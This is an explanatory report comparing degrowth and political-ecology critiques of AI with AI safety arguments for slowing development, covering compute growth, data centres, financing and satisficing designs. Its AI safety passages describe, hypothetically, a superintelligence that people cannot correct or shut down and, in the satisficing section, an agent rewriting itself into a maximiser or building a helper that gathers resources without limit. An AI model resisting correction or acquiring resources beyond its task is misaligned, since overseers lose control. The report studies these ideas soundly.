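# Degrowth and ecological critiques of AI development, compared with AI safety arguments for slowing it

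## What the dispute is about

Two groups of critics want companies to build less artificial intelligence (AI) or to build it more slowly, largely for different reasons. Degrowth economists and political ecologists object to the energy, water and minerals that AI uses, and to the kind of economy it serves. AI safety advocates fear that people will misuse very capable systems or lose control of them, and some expect human extinction if the race to build them continues. Developers and their supporters think both groups are mistaken, or at least propose the wrong remedy, and want building to continue. Much of the dispute concerns computer chips and the data centers that house them.

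### How developers build and run a model

Most of the recent argument is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model is a very large set of numbers that determine how software continues a piece of text. In training, computers run text through the model, compare its prediction of each next word with the word that follows, and adjust the numbers slightly to make the predictions more accurate. Later training adjusts the numbers again to favour answers that people prefer or that solve a set problem.

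Training a recent frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes about 100 septillion (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) simple calculations, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, finishing would take some 400 million years. At the three developers the guide compares, the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development. Experiments, dead ends and unreleased models took up much of the rest.

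Once training is over, the developer runs the model for users, a stage called inference. A chatbot reply takes something like 100 trillion calculations, so one training run uses about as much computing as a trillion replies. ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users by June 2026, and a thousand messages from each would produce a trillion replies. AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, reading files and running other software, need far more computing per request than chatbots do.

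In AI, "compute" means the computing power that trains and runs models, and the chips and buildings that supply it. Developers keep adding compute because so far it has made their models better. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the amount used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that this growth has been a major driver of better performance. Improving models by using more compute, data and money is known as scaling. Scaling also makes commercial sense, since better models attract more customers, whose requests need more chips. Hardware and software become more efficient every year, but Ostrovsky finds that larger models and rising demand have outweighed the savings.

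Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. These figures cover only new capacity. Total capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year as of November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

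### What a data centre consists of

An AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Operators pack the chips tightly because the chips have to exchange data quickly. One standard rack, a cabinet just over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

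Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the room to large chillers. Some sites evaporate water in cooling towers and have to replace what they lose. Others blow air over the chillers' coils and can reuse far more of the water. The remaining equipment supplies power and includes a grid connection, diesel generators for emergencies and, in many cases, gas turbines on the site. The plans for one data centre serving Anthropic, the developer of Claude, include 238 diesel generators.

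An AI data centre is one or more neighbouring buildings of this sort with a common owner or operator. The largest known by power is Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that its computers draw 1,037 megawatts, enough for a city the size of San Diego. Such a site is hard to hide because its outdoor cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. That may be partly why so many different critics of AI have focused their opposition on data centres.

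### Degrowth, post-growth and political ecology

"Growth" in this dispute means growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Degrowth is a planned, democratic reduction of energy and material use in rich countries, meant to raise wellbeing and equality. Definitions vary. The French economist Timothée Parrique, in *A response to The Financial Times* (2025), describes degrowth as a "downscaling of production and consumption to reduce ecological footprints" that must be democratic, fair and compatible with wellbeing. In *Defining degrowth* (2025), he complains that writers mostly define the term in passing, and he collects the misreadings that result, including "centrally planned recession" and "eco-austerity".

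The most common of these confusions is between degrowth and recession. INSEE, the French statistics office, defines a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, and *Degrowth and prejudices*, an article on the French blog Bon Pote, contrasts degrowth with this definition. The definition doesn't consider what the country has stopped producing or who has lost work, and governments normally try to end a recession as fast as they can. Degrowth starts with reducing the use of energy and materials. Jason Hickel, one of its best-known advocates, adds in *What does degrowth mean?* (2021) that the reduction must also lessen inequality and improve people's lives. A government that followed this advice would shrink damaging and less necessary industries and expand useful ones, perhaps producing fewer private jets and more buses. GDP would probably fall as a result, but Kallis, Hickel and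 colleagues (2025) insist in *Post-growth*, a review by nine of the field's leading researchers, that this is not the goal. Critics reply that the distinction is harder to maintain in practice, since there is no historical case of the poorest gaining while an economy shrank.

Post-growth is a family of views that reject GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. It includes steady-state economics, the "Doughnut" (a scheme for meeting everyone's basic needs without overloading the planet), and degrowth, which is the most openly anti-capitalist of them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three main reasons adherents give: economic activity is tightly bound to energy and material use, extra income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs, and growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway.

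Political ecology, a neighbouring field, studies how power and economic interests determine who gains from the use of nature and who bears the damage. A political ecologist studying a data centre would ask who owns it, whose water it uses, and who mined the metals in its chips and on what terms.

### From *The Limits to Growth* to a movement

*The Limits to Growth* appeared in 1972 as a report for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. Its researchers had built a computer model of the world's population, food, industry, services, pollution and non-renewable resources, fitted it to the years 1900 to 1970, and run it forward to 2100. In the run that assumed no change in human decision-making, industry uses a growing share of the available resources until they run short. Industry then collapses, which brings down services and the food supply, and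 finally the population falls.

Many economists answered that scarcity raises prices, and that high prices lead people to invent substitutes. Falling commodity prices in the 1980s seemed to support this view. Kallis and colleagues point out that this run showed no scarcity before the 2010s, and that events since 1972 have most closely followed another run, which starts with twice the resources and still ends in collapse, but later and from pollution. They concede that a good fit over five fairly stable decades does not show that collapse will come at any particular date.

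The argument about the report continues, but more critics of growth now worry about the effects of burning fossil fuels than about running out of them. Many use planetary boundaries, which are estimated limits on pressures such as carbon emissions and water use, beyond which the Earth system may become unstable. Kallis and colleagues counted six of the nine boundaries as crossed, and a year later O'Neill and colleagues counted seven.

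Steady-state economics developed around the same time as the report. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a Romanian-born economist, argued in the early 1970s that all production turns usable energy and matter into waste, so no economy can grow forever. His former student Herman Daly concluded that an economy should hold its use of resources constant, at a level that nature can sustain. Degrowth advocates add that rich countries are already well above that level and would have to reduce their use before holding it constant.

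The word "degrowth" comes from the French *décroissance*, which the philosopher André Gorz used in 1972 at a debate organised by the magazine *Nouvel Observateur*, according to EHNE, an encyclopedia of European history. He asked whether capitalism could survive if material production stopped growing or even declined. degrowth.info's *A History Of Degrowth* dates the idea from that debate, whereas Parrique dates the term from the early 2000s. The dates conflict less than they seem to, because a movement took up the word only in 2001, when activists launched it as a slogan against growth. *What is Degrowth?*, by Martinez-Alier, Demaria and colleagues, calls it a "missile word", meaning one that starts an argument. According to writers on degrowth.info, the movement spread from France to Spain, Italy, Belgium, Switzerland and Québec, and became international with the first degrowth conference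 in 2008.

Academics took up degrowth after activists did. Weiss and Cattaneo (2017), in *Degrowth*, reviewed 91 articles from 2006 to 2015 and found mainly conceptual essays up to 2012, with more modelling and empirical work after that. Researchers turned to AI late, and O'Neill and colleagues name only two earlier studies that connect it with post-growth thinking.

### AI safety and superintelligence

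In this report, "AI safety" means research and advocacy concerned with catastrophic harm from advanced AI, though people also use the term for problems such as biased hiring software and chatbots that harm teenagers. One concern is misuse, such as someone using AI to help make a weapon. The other is loss of control, a worry based on what researchers call the alignment problem, the difficulty of ensuring that AI systems act in line with human intentions and values and do no unintended harm. O'Neill and colleagues, who approach the subject from economics, agree with safety researchers that nobody has solved this problem.

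The problem grows more serious as systems become more capable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do almost any intellectual task that a human can, and superintelligence would surpass humans in nearly all cognitive work. AGI might lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which a system that is good at AI research designs a better successor, which designs a better one still, perhaps faster than people can check the results. If a superintelligent system pursued goals of its own, people might be unable to correct it or shut it down, which is why some writers think that building one would probably lead to human extinction. Since more capable models have so far required more compute, many who hold this view see chips and data centres as a way to slow development.

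### Three complaints in one debate

Public debate about AI often conflates three complaints that require different evidence and remedies. One is that AI uses too much electricity, water, metal and land. Measurement can settle much of this. By mid-2026, AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable with the peak demand of New York state.

A second complaint is that AI serves the wrong ends, which measuring its electricity use cannot settle. Michael Kwet makes this complaint in his book *Digital Degrowth*, in an excerpt published by the American news site Truthdig. Kwet is deeply hostile to the technology industry, but he thinks that people preoccupied with data centres often grossly overstate their effects, which he regards as mostly local or national. He sees greater harm in the way the digital economy concentrates wealth among elites, and in trade in which poor countries give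 up more materials and labour than they get back.

The remaining complaint is that AI is too dangerous, whatever it consumes and whoever profits.

If every data centre ran on solar power and recycled its water, the objection to the amount of resources AI uses would weaken but not disappear, because solar panels and chips still require metals and land. Kwet's objection would remain, and solar power would not make an uncontrollable system safer. If researchers solved the alignment problem and every system did exactly what its owner wanted, much of the fear of losing control would go away, but anyone who sees the owners as the problem would have more to worry about.

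All three complaints, however, give people a reason to restrict data centres, so people who agree on little else can support the same measure. One example is the moratorium bill in the US Congress, which would temporarily ban building or enlarging data centres.

Four positions have formed around these complaints, including one that largely rejects them. Degrowth and post-growth economists want AI to fit within a planned reduction of energy and material use, and some, including O'Neill and colleagues, also argue that an economy organised around growth will produce more dangerous AI. Political ecologists give priority to ownership and power, and want to change who controls the technology and who lives beside its mines, power plants and waste. AI safety advocates want developers to slow or stop work on more capable frontier models until someone can show how to keep them under control. A fourth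 group wants to keep building AI, expects large benefits and thinks most of the harms have specific remedies. In *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), for example, ITIF argues that whether data centres push up household electricity bills depends on market rules, which policymakers can change.

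## The degrowth case against AI expansion

The most developed degrowth argument about AI comes from O'Neill and colleagues, economists and sustainability researchers mostly at the University of Barcelona. They extend the "alignment problem" from AI safety to the economy, calling it the "economic alignment problem". They argue that the economy already fails to deliver what people want because it puts growth ahead of wellbeing and a stable environment, and that the AI it produces will probably have the same defect.

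Unlike many critics of growth, they expect AI to become extremely powerful. They calculate that between 2019 and 2025, the length of task that a model can finish four times out of five, measured by the time a human professional would need, doubled about every seven months. If that continues, models in 2030 will be some 5,000 times as capable by this measure as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Task length is a loose measure of capability, and they accept that the trend may not hold for real-world work. Still, they think AI could pose a greater existential risk than climate change or biodiversity loss.

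### From economic growth to dangerous machines

The degrowth argument begins with companies' incentives. Google, OpenAI and their rivals invest in systems that bring them higher profits, more data and a larger market share, such as systems that replace paid workers.

O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations to see whose work this threatens. They used a survey in which workers rated how satisfying and meaningful their jobs were, and two sets of estimates of each job's exposure to automation. In the 2013 estimates, the most exposed jobs were clearly less satisfying. In the 2023 estimates, which cover language models, that pattern disappears and may slightly reverse. The researchers conclude that AI now threatens work that people value, such as teaching and therapy. The evidence for a reversal is thin, since the newer estimates account for only about 1 per cent of the differences in satisfaction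 and the survey dates from 2013 to 2015. Also, a task counts as exposed if software could halve the time it takes, which might improve a job as easily as eliminate it.

Competition also pushes developers to move quickly. A developer that spends longer on testing gives its rivals time to win its customers, so companies put profit ahead of safety and sustainability even if the people in them would prefer otherwise.

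On this view, greater efficiency doesn't relieve the pressure, because a factory that needs less energy per item tends to make more items. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has grown about 1.4-fold a year, while the compute used to train frontier models has grown almost fivefold a year, although these figures don't show that efficiency gains caused the extra demand. Taffel (2026) similarly argues that digital technology in general was supposed to displace dirty industries but has added its own mining, electricity use and toxic waste.

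Supporters of AI often reply that it will help solve environmental problems. In a literature review that two of the Barcelona team co-wrote, over 80 per cent of studies portrayed AI's environmental effects as positive. But most of those studies considered a particular application, such as managing a power grid, and left out the effects on the wider economy. O'Neill and colleagues add that vested interests, misinformation and political inaction hold back climate policy, rather than a lack of knowledge. Renewable energy is already cheaper than fossil fuels, and more capable AI would not necessarily remove these obstacles.

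### What it could mean to train AI for growth

Some degrowth critics write that developing AGI in a growth economy would mean "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". Taken literally, this is wrong, because GDP plays no part in how developers train a model.

The claim makes more sense as one about competitive pressure. Two developers might each want six more months to test a new model. If only one waits, it loses customers and investors, so both release early. This can happen even if nobody at either company cares about growth and no machine has been programmed to pursue it.

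Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, worked out an extreme version of this idea well before ChatGPT. The article is a thought experiment. It assumes that engineers have solved the technical alignment problem, so that every system does what the market asks of it, and that governments have largely stopped interfering in markets. Companies that keep more of their earnings can invest more and grow faster, so over time they crowd out the others, much as natural selection favours organisms that leave more offspring. What a company keeps is given by a simple sum:

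retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

Pueyo then considers how each term changes when superintelligent machines help companies raise the total. Wages fall to whatever keeps a worker alive, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Machines might not be cheaper, because they need scarce elements, while human bodies consist of common ones that nature recycles. Payments to owners disappear as well. Software can decide where to invest, so owners no longer do anything useful, and a company that pays them dividends grows more slowly than one that has no real owners. In the end, companies produce mainly for one another's investment, which benefits no one.

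Pueyo finds some hope in the possibility that the rich would lose everything too, since that would give them a reason to support a different economy. The proposed remedy is to change what markets reward. Companies would publish a "common good balance sheet" covering their social and environmental performance, and possibly how dangerous their software is. Customers and governments would then favour the companies that did well.

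The weak point of the thought experiment is its assumption that owners and governments fail to control companies. Owners appoint boards and can demand dividends, and legislatures can tax companies or break them up. Pueyo expects global competition and dependence on computers to make such measures steadily harder, which is plausible, but they wouldn't necessarily fail. The thought experiment does show that solving the technical problem wouldn't be enough if the market rewarded the wrong things.

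A workers' cooperative that gave a superintelligent system a badly specified goal would be in as much trouble as a corporation. Once the argument rests on competition, it no longer depends on capitalism or growth. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons and a large secret biological weapons programme without a capitalist economy. If one country gave up growth while its rivals went on building AI, its government would still have the same reasons to race.

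### The proposed remedies

O'Neill and colleagues match eight challenges from AI with policies that post-growth researchers already favour.

| Challenge | Proposed policies |
|---|---|
| Machines replace human labour | Job guarantee, shorter working hours, universal basic income or universal public services |
| Rising inequality | Progressive taxation, maximum income or wealth |
| Rebound effect | Resource caps, Pigouvian taxes |
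| Arms race between large technology companies | Democratic ownership, not-for-profit business models |
| Unequal power and exchange between countries | AI as a global commons, international development of AI, new measures of progress |
| Undemocratic decisions | Polycentric governance, public deliberation, direct and economic democracy |
| People lose their sense of purpose and identity | Collective self-limitation, a job guarantee, identities that depend less on paid work |
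| The alignment problem | An economy aligned with wellbeing and sustainability, satisficing instead of optimising, tool AI before agentic AI |

Few of these policies are specific to AI. Degrowth writers were already proposing a basic income, shorter working hours and a job guarantee more often than any other policies, but AI affects the choice between them. The paper cautions that a basic income alone would leave people with money but no purpose, so it favors spending the gains from automation on jobs that markets undervalue, such as mental health support and restoring damaged land.

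A resource cap limits how much of a resource can be used and lets its price change. A Pigouvian tax adds the cost of environmental damage to the price and lets the quantity change. Suppose a country allows its data centres 50 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. If new chips do twice as much work per unit of energy, operators can answer twice as many requests within the same limit. Now suppose the country instead taxes electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and an operator earns 50 cents from each kilowatt-hour it uses. With chips twice as efficient, it might earn a dollar. The tax would then fall from a fifth of its revenue to a tenth, and consumption could rise until the government raised the rate. This is why people who worry about rebound tend to prefer caps.

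A compute budget would limit computation itself, so more efficient chips would reduce electricity use. O'Neill and colleagues mention the idea only briefly and don't specify how large a budget should be or whether it would apply to a model, a company or a country.

They also say high taxes would leave only those energy-intensive uses of AI whose benefits are in proportion to their cost. That is true only if the people who benefit most can also pay most. Elsewhere in the article, they object to markets because they favour those with money. A hedge fund could outbid a clinic for taxed electricity, or for permits under a cap if the government auctioned them. A cap would protect the clinic only if somebody reserved a share for it.

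Some degrowth advocates want to treat AI as a global commons, a resource that its users manage together under rules they make themselves. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can do this with fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. For larger problems she favoured polycentric governance, in which many overlapping bodies share authority. Data cooperatives, public computing centres and jointly developed open models are early attempts at something similar for AI. Open models are harder to manage this way than pastures, however. Villagers can exclude a neighbour who grazes too many cows, but anyone can copy a published model, and the group that released it cannot take it back from someone who misuses it.

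The paper proposes turning the leading AI developers into collectively owned non-profits with a social purpose. It also argues that there is a strong case for nationalising AI development or moving it to an international institution like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It cites research suggesting that cooperatives and non-profits respond better to people's needs and to environmental problems, but it does not compare how carefully different kinds of owner test AI. The best-known precedent is OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015 but set up a profit-making arm in 2019 because it could not raise enough money for compute. This fits the paper's view that the surrounding economy shapes AI developers, and it suggests that converting a single company would achieve little.

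### A farming service judged against the Doughnut

O'Neill and colleagues propose using the Doughnut, a framework by the economist Kate Raworth, to decide which uses of AI are worth having. Its inner ring sets social minimums, in areas such as health, education and employment, below which nobody should fall. Its outer ring sets ecological limits, in areas such as climate change and water use. They illustrate it with a hypothetical future in which AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. In this future, smarter farming reduces land conversion and nutrient pollution, while data centres increase water use and carbon emissions.

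A single product shows how the test would work. Suppose a company sells farmers an AI service that tells them where to spread fertiliser and how much. Less nitrogen runs into rivers, and better yields on existing fields reduce the pressure to clear new ones. The servers use electricity, but making less fertiliser saves energy. It is fair to add those two effects, since both concern the climate, and the total may well be favourable.

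If servers in a dry district evaporate water for cooling, cleaner rivers elsewhere don't make up for it. They also don't make up for the agricultural advisers who lose their work, or for farmers' dependence on a company that holds the data from every field and can raise its prices at will.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would price all these effects and justify the service if the total were positive. Under the Doughnut, a surplus on one threshold cannot offset a shortfall on another, so the company would have to change the product. It might run a smaller model on existing computers, choose cooling that recycles its water, give a farmers' cooperative control of the data and help the advisers find other work.

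The test would rule out far too much if applied strictly. The world has already crossed the climate boundary and most others, so almost any project, even a new hospital, pushes it slightly further past at least one of them. To avoid this, somebody has to decide what share of the permitted total each sector may use. Farmers, patients and AI companies will disagree about those shares, and the Doughnut does not resolve that disagreement.

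### Whether a machine that wants enough is safe

O'Neill and colleagues also recommend the same principle for AI systems themselves. They start from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. Several leading AI researchers blame this kind of danger on optimisation, the pursuit of as much of something as possible. O'Neill and colleagues propose satisficing instead, which they define as meeting several thresholds at once, none of which can stand in for another, without pushing any single objective to the extreme. They suggest that an AI tasked with getting humanity into the Doughnut is less likely to end in disaster than one tasked with maximising GDP.

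Alignment theorists considered satisficing years ago and found a difficulty. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI that will settle for an expected nine paperclips. It can stop as soon as it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten, which looks much safer than an AI that wants as many as it can get. But suppose it can rewrite its own program. A system that maximises paperclips will, on average, make at least as many as one that doesn't:

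expected paperclips with a maximiser ≥ expected paperclips with a satisficer

A satisficer with a complicated plan for reaching nine paperclips could instead take the easy route of turning itself into a maximiser and letting that do the work. The title somewhat overstates the case, because a satisficer is indifferent between plans that are good enough and may never choose this one, though its goal doesn't rule it out. The AI could also leave its own program alone and build a helper that gathers resources without limit. It could then lose interest once it had its nine paperclips, while the helper carried on.

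Armstrong did not think the idea was hopeless. GreaterWrong's *Satisficer* index lists several of his later posts, including *Defining a limited satisficer* and *Creating a satisficer*, both from March 2015. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed another approach, the quantilizer, in 2016. It starts from a set of actions that are probably safe, such as those a person might take, ranks them by how well they serve the goal, and picks at random from, say, the best tenth. No action can become more than ten times as likely as it was originally. If a person would do something catastrophic one time in a million, the quantilizer will do it at most one time in 100,000. However, the guarantee weakens over many decisions, and it is only as good as the original set. Choosing from a smaller top fraction gives better results but less protection.

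*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes another family of algorithms, which in their simplest form are designed to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. An agent with a target of ten paperclips misses it by making too many as well as too few. But the agent could also average ten by tossing a coin to decide between making none and making twenty, so a target for the average is not enough by itself.

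The definition of satisficing in O'Neill and colleagues improves on a single target by including ceilings, so a plan to cover the Earth in machinery would fail on land, water and climate even if it met every human need. Armstrong's objection still applies, because it is about how an agent reaches its target. An AI that had to be sure of meeting twenty thresholds would have more use for money, computers and control than one that had to make nine paperclips. It could also build a maximiser to increase the chance of meeting all twenty as far as possible. And since the world is currently far outside the Doughnut, an AI told to get there would push as hard as a maximiser for a long time before it could settle for anything.

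Any list of thresholds may also leave something out. Most of the Doughnut's social indicators record the share of people who lack something, so a world with far fewer people could satisfy both rings. One can add a threshold for population, but others may still be missing. The paper excludes extremes by definition, which states the desired result but doesn't give an agent a rule for choosing between the remaining plans.

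Satisficing works better as a rule for human institutions. An electricity cap is imposed from outside, so it doesn't depend on a model's goals as long as people can enforce it. Armstrong's argument also assumes an AI that can act and alter itself, which the authors would prefer companies not build.

### Tools, agents and conviviality

They prefer tool AI, which helps a person with a particular problem, to agentic AI, which makes decisions on people's behalf. Their example of a tool is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They also support computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others' proposal for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. Tools suit both of their concerns because they are easier to control and fit Ivan Illich's idea of convivial technology, which people can direct for themselves and which leaves them more independent.

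Whether an AI tool really is convivial is open to doubt. Meyers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in a degrowth context*, tested a modest one with a matrix that the degrowth researcher Andrea Vetter had devised. The matrix has five dimensions:

- relatedness, or what a technology does to relations between people
- access, or who can make and use it
- adaptability, or whether people can change it, repair it or do without it
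- bio-interaction, or how it affects living things
- appropriateness, or whether it suits the place and the purpose

One considers each at four levels: materials, production, use and infrastructure. The boxes contain pairs of opposites such as "abstract" and "comprehensible".

Meyers studied predictive maintenance, which uses machine learning and sensor readings to predict when a factory machine will need repair. It can prevent leaks and waste, and it only issues alerts. Meyers covered appropriateness by choosing a specific setting, then examined the other four dimensions at all four levels. Each of the sixteen combinations conflicted with conviviality in at least one way. At the level of materials, for instance, the electronics need rare earth elements from mines with a history of human rights abuses. Only a few companies can make the chips. In use, workers cannot see why the system flags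 a machine, and the data are often stored on a distant company's servers.

Meyers was looking for limitations, and the results table omits any terms on which machine learning does well, so the results should not be read as a score of zero out of sixteen. Digital technology in general also does poorly on the matrix, since even a smartphone's owner cannot see how it works. But an application that only advises people is a tool by almost any definition, and if it conflicts with conviviality at every level, then being a tool is not enough to make a technology convivial.

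Larger models would presumably do worse on complexity and infrastructure, since Meyers expects these problems to vary with size. Anyone who can write a sentence can use a chatbot, an advantage that factory software lacks.

Meyers leaves room for machine learning within degrowth. Illich thought a convivial society could contain some non-convivial tools, provided it kept a healthy balance. The article recommends open-source models that people can understand, recycled electronics, low-energy algorithms, community-run cloud services, and democratic discussion at work about whether to use machine learning at all.

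### Decomputing and digital degrowth

Other writers want a more complete break. Dan McQuillan of Goldsmiths, University of London, calls his position "decomputing", which combines degrowth with a political critique of technology. He argues in *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover* that AI depends on scale, and that governments have become vulnerable to it because they are themselves centralised and bureaucratic.

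McQuillan's main example is the US Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk led at the start of Donald Trump's second term. Its staff had 30 days to review 76,000 contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. By the second day they had a language model ready to sort the contracts, with instructions to mark diversity programmes for cancellation and spare direct support for patient care. He thinks officials wanted the speed because it let them dismantle services while appearing to modernise them.

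He proposes workers' and people's councils that would use Vetter's questions to decide what technology to accept. These councils might grow out of union branches or parent-teacher associations. He also wants people to resist large data centres through their own assemblies, without appealing to existing authorities. Such resistance would oppose both the physical growth of AI and the remoteness of the people who make decisions about it. In *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026), he rejects digital sovereignty, the policy of building national alternatives to American technology, because he thinks it helps the far right.

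McQuillan also says that a language model "literally understands nothing", and he treats AGI as a belief of his opponents. This is hard to reconcile with O'Neill and colleagues' evidence that AI systems match or exceed the average person in reading comprehension, competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions. His case against the contract review would hold without this claim, because a more competent model following the same instructions would have cancelled the same programmes, perhaps more thoroughly.

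The two positions differ most over the future. The Barcelona team imagines that AGI might work out how to meet everyone's needs without relying on prices, and that citizens could then choose among its plans by direct vote. McQuillan thinks handing that much planning to a central system would repeat the original mistake.

Michael Kwet's *Digital Degrowth* treats ownership as the first thing to change. His programme, the Digital Tech Deal, would phase out intellectual property and put platforms and computing infrastructure under social ownership. Kwet also wants the digital economy to stay within planetary boundaries, but an electricity cap that left the same few companies in charge would achieve little of his programme.

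Computer scientists have begun to study how a society might reduce its computing in practice. Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025), in *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, think the main obstacle is the ratchet effect, by which a technology becomes hard to reverse once a society has organised itself around it. For example, when a bank closes its branches because most customers use an app, the other customers have to get a phone, and the bank has even less reason to reopen. Anyone who gives up the app alone gains little and loses access to an account.

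This makes digital degrowth very difficult for individuals, so Girard and colleagues want researchers to develop methods and tools that help people detach together from digital habits and infrastructure. They expect simplification to have a better chance if it starts from below and involves users. Their research grew out of a project in which five students in Grenoble built a solar-powered web server from a salvaged smartphone. A phone can host a simple website but cannot run a frontier model, so a society that chose this path would have to do without much of what AI companies now sell.

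## The political ecology case: AI, capital and extraction

Political ecologists start from who owns the economy rather than from its size, as degrowth economists do. Most political ecologists who write about AI are Marxists or borrow heavily from Marx. They argue that the industry uses so much electricity, water and metal because of who its owners are and why they invest. If they are right, better chips and cleaner power will not reduce total use of these resources, because the owners will still have the same reasons to build.

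In the American socialist magazine Monthly Review, Li (2026) argues that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and their Chinese counterparts treat computing capacity as a strategic asset. A company with more capacity attracts more users, and their data help it stay ahead. Each improvement takes disproportionately more compute than the last, so keeping up gets more expensive. Li concludes, much as O'Neill and colleagues do, that no company can stop alone, even though the industry builds far more than society needs.

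The Marxists add to this picture of a race by describing where the money comes from and what investors have to do once they have spent it.

### Building ahead of demand

Their account starts with surplus capital, money that its owners cannot reinvest at a good profit in the business that earned it. Suppose a company already handles most of the world's web searches. Spending another $50 billion on search would win it few new users, so it must hand the money to shareholders or find something else to build. Rosa Luxemburg, a Marxist of the early twentieth century, thought imperial expansion gave such money an outlet. Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy argued in 1966 that an economy of giant companies produces more surplus than those companies can profitably use. Ugalde, in *Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Economics*, extends this tradition to AI, which can absorb almost any sum. *Beyond techno-feudalism*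 (2026) also attributes the AI boom to monopolies and finance, and rejects the popular idea that technology companies are replacing capitalism with a new feudalism.

John Bellamy Foster, a sociologist and the editor of Monthly Review, collects figures on corporate investment in his essay *The Fetishism of AI*, reprinted in the Indian magazine Janata Weekly. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta together invested $150 billion in 2022 and $360 billion in 2025, and planned to invest $650 billion in 2026. Twenty-one other large American companies, including ExxonMobil, Walmart and the biggest carmakers, railways and defence contractors, expected to invest a combined $180 billion.

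Foster also reports that five technology companies invested $561 billion in AI between 2023 and 2025 and took in $35 billion from it. The comparison makes the investment look worse than it was, because it sets the full price of the equipment against income from only its first years of use. Still, the companies clearly built well ahead of their revenue. Foster compares them with nineteenth-century American railway companies, which also relied on credit, government support and expected profits.

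But railway track lasts for decades, and if its owner goes bankrupt, another company can run trains on it. AI chips last three or four years, according to Kate Crawford, who wrote *Atlas of AI*, and the architect Marina Otero Verzier. In a conversation in Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*, Otero puts computing equipment at 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre, power generation at 25 per cent, and land and buildings at 15 per cent.

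If a company spends $10 billion on a site, about $6 billion goes on equipment that will be worth little in four years, a loss of some $4 million a day whether or not anyone uses the chips. Once the company has bought the chips, it gains from any use that brings in more than they cost to run. It may give a chatbot away to attract customers, sell spare capacity at a discount, or add AI summaries to a search engine whose users never asked for them. Foster thinks companies are putting AI into so many apps because the market for it is too small, so they have to create the demand they guessed at when they built.

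### Scale as a business strategy

The AI Now Institute, an American group that studies the power of technology companies, argues that the pursuit of expensive, large-scale AI was a business decision that kept the market in the hands of the few companies that could afford it. Smaller models were an alternative. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model called R1, which matched leading American models with far less compute.

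American companies sell small models too, but AI Now warns against mistaking this for a change of direction. The companies offer small models alongside ever larger ones, and expect efficiency to bring in more customers. After DeepSeek's release, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted "exponentially more demand" as AI became cheaper.

AI Now is right that companies chose scale, but a company that refused to scale would have had a weaker product and would have had to give up the aim of building the most capable models possible. DeepSeek showed that a developer could match the capability of existing models more cheaply, but surpassing them is harder, and AI Now accepts that progress at the frontier still depends on scale.

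AI Now's argument about politics is stronger. By early 2025, seven technology companies made up more than 30 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, partly because of the AI boom. A fall in their shares would hurt pension funds and voters, so governments have a reason to keep the boom going. Public money for data centres then protects private investments, and once the power lines and buildings exist, electricity customers and taxpayers may keep paying for them whatever happens to AI.

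### Borrowing for data centres

Much of the early spending came from the companies' own profits, but debt now funds a larger share. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) said that AI investment had supported global growth, but warned that its financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a developer that spends the money on the same company's chips. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a customer. The Bank thinks such links make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others.

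The Bank of England expects the largest cloud computing companies, known as hyperscalers, to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this is over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8 per cent of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. With chipmakers and data centre operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government, and the Bank expects it to need still more in 2027.

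Bonds are only part of what these companies owe. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) gives the Bank's total as just over $4 trillion, including leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment or services. These commitments matter to the Marxist argument because they are hard to reverse. A company that has signed a long lease on a data centre has to pay for it even if customers lose interest, so it has a strong reason to find a use for it.

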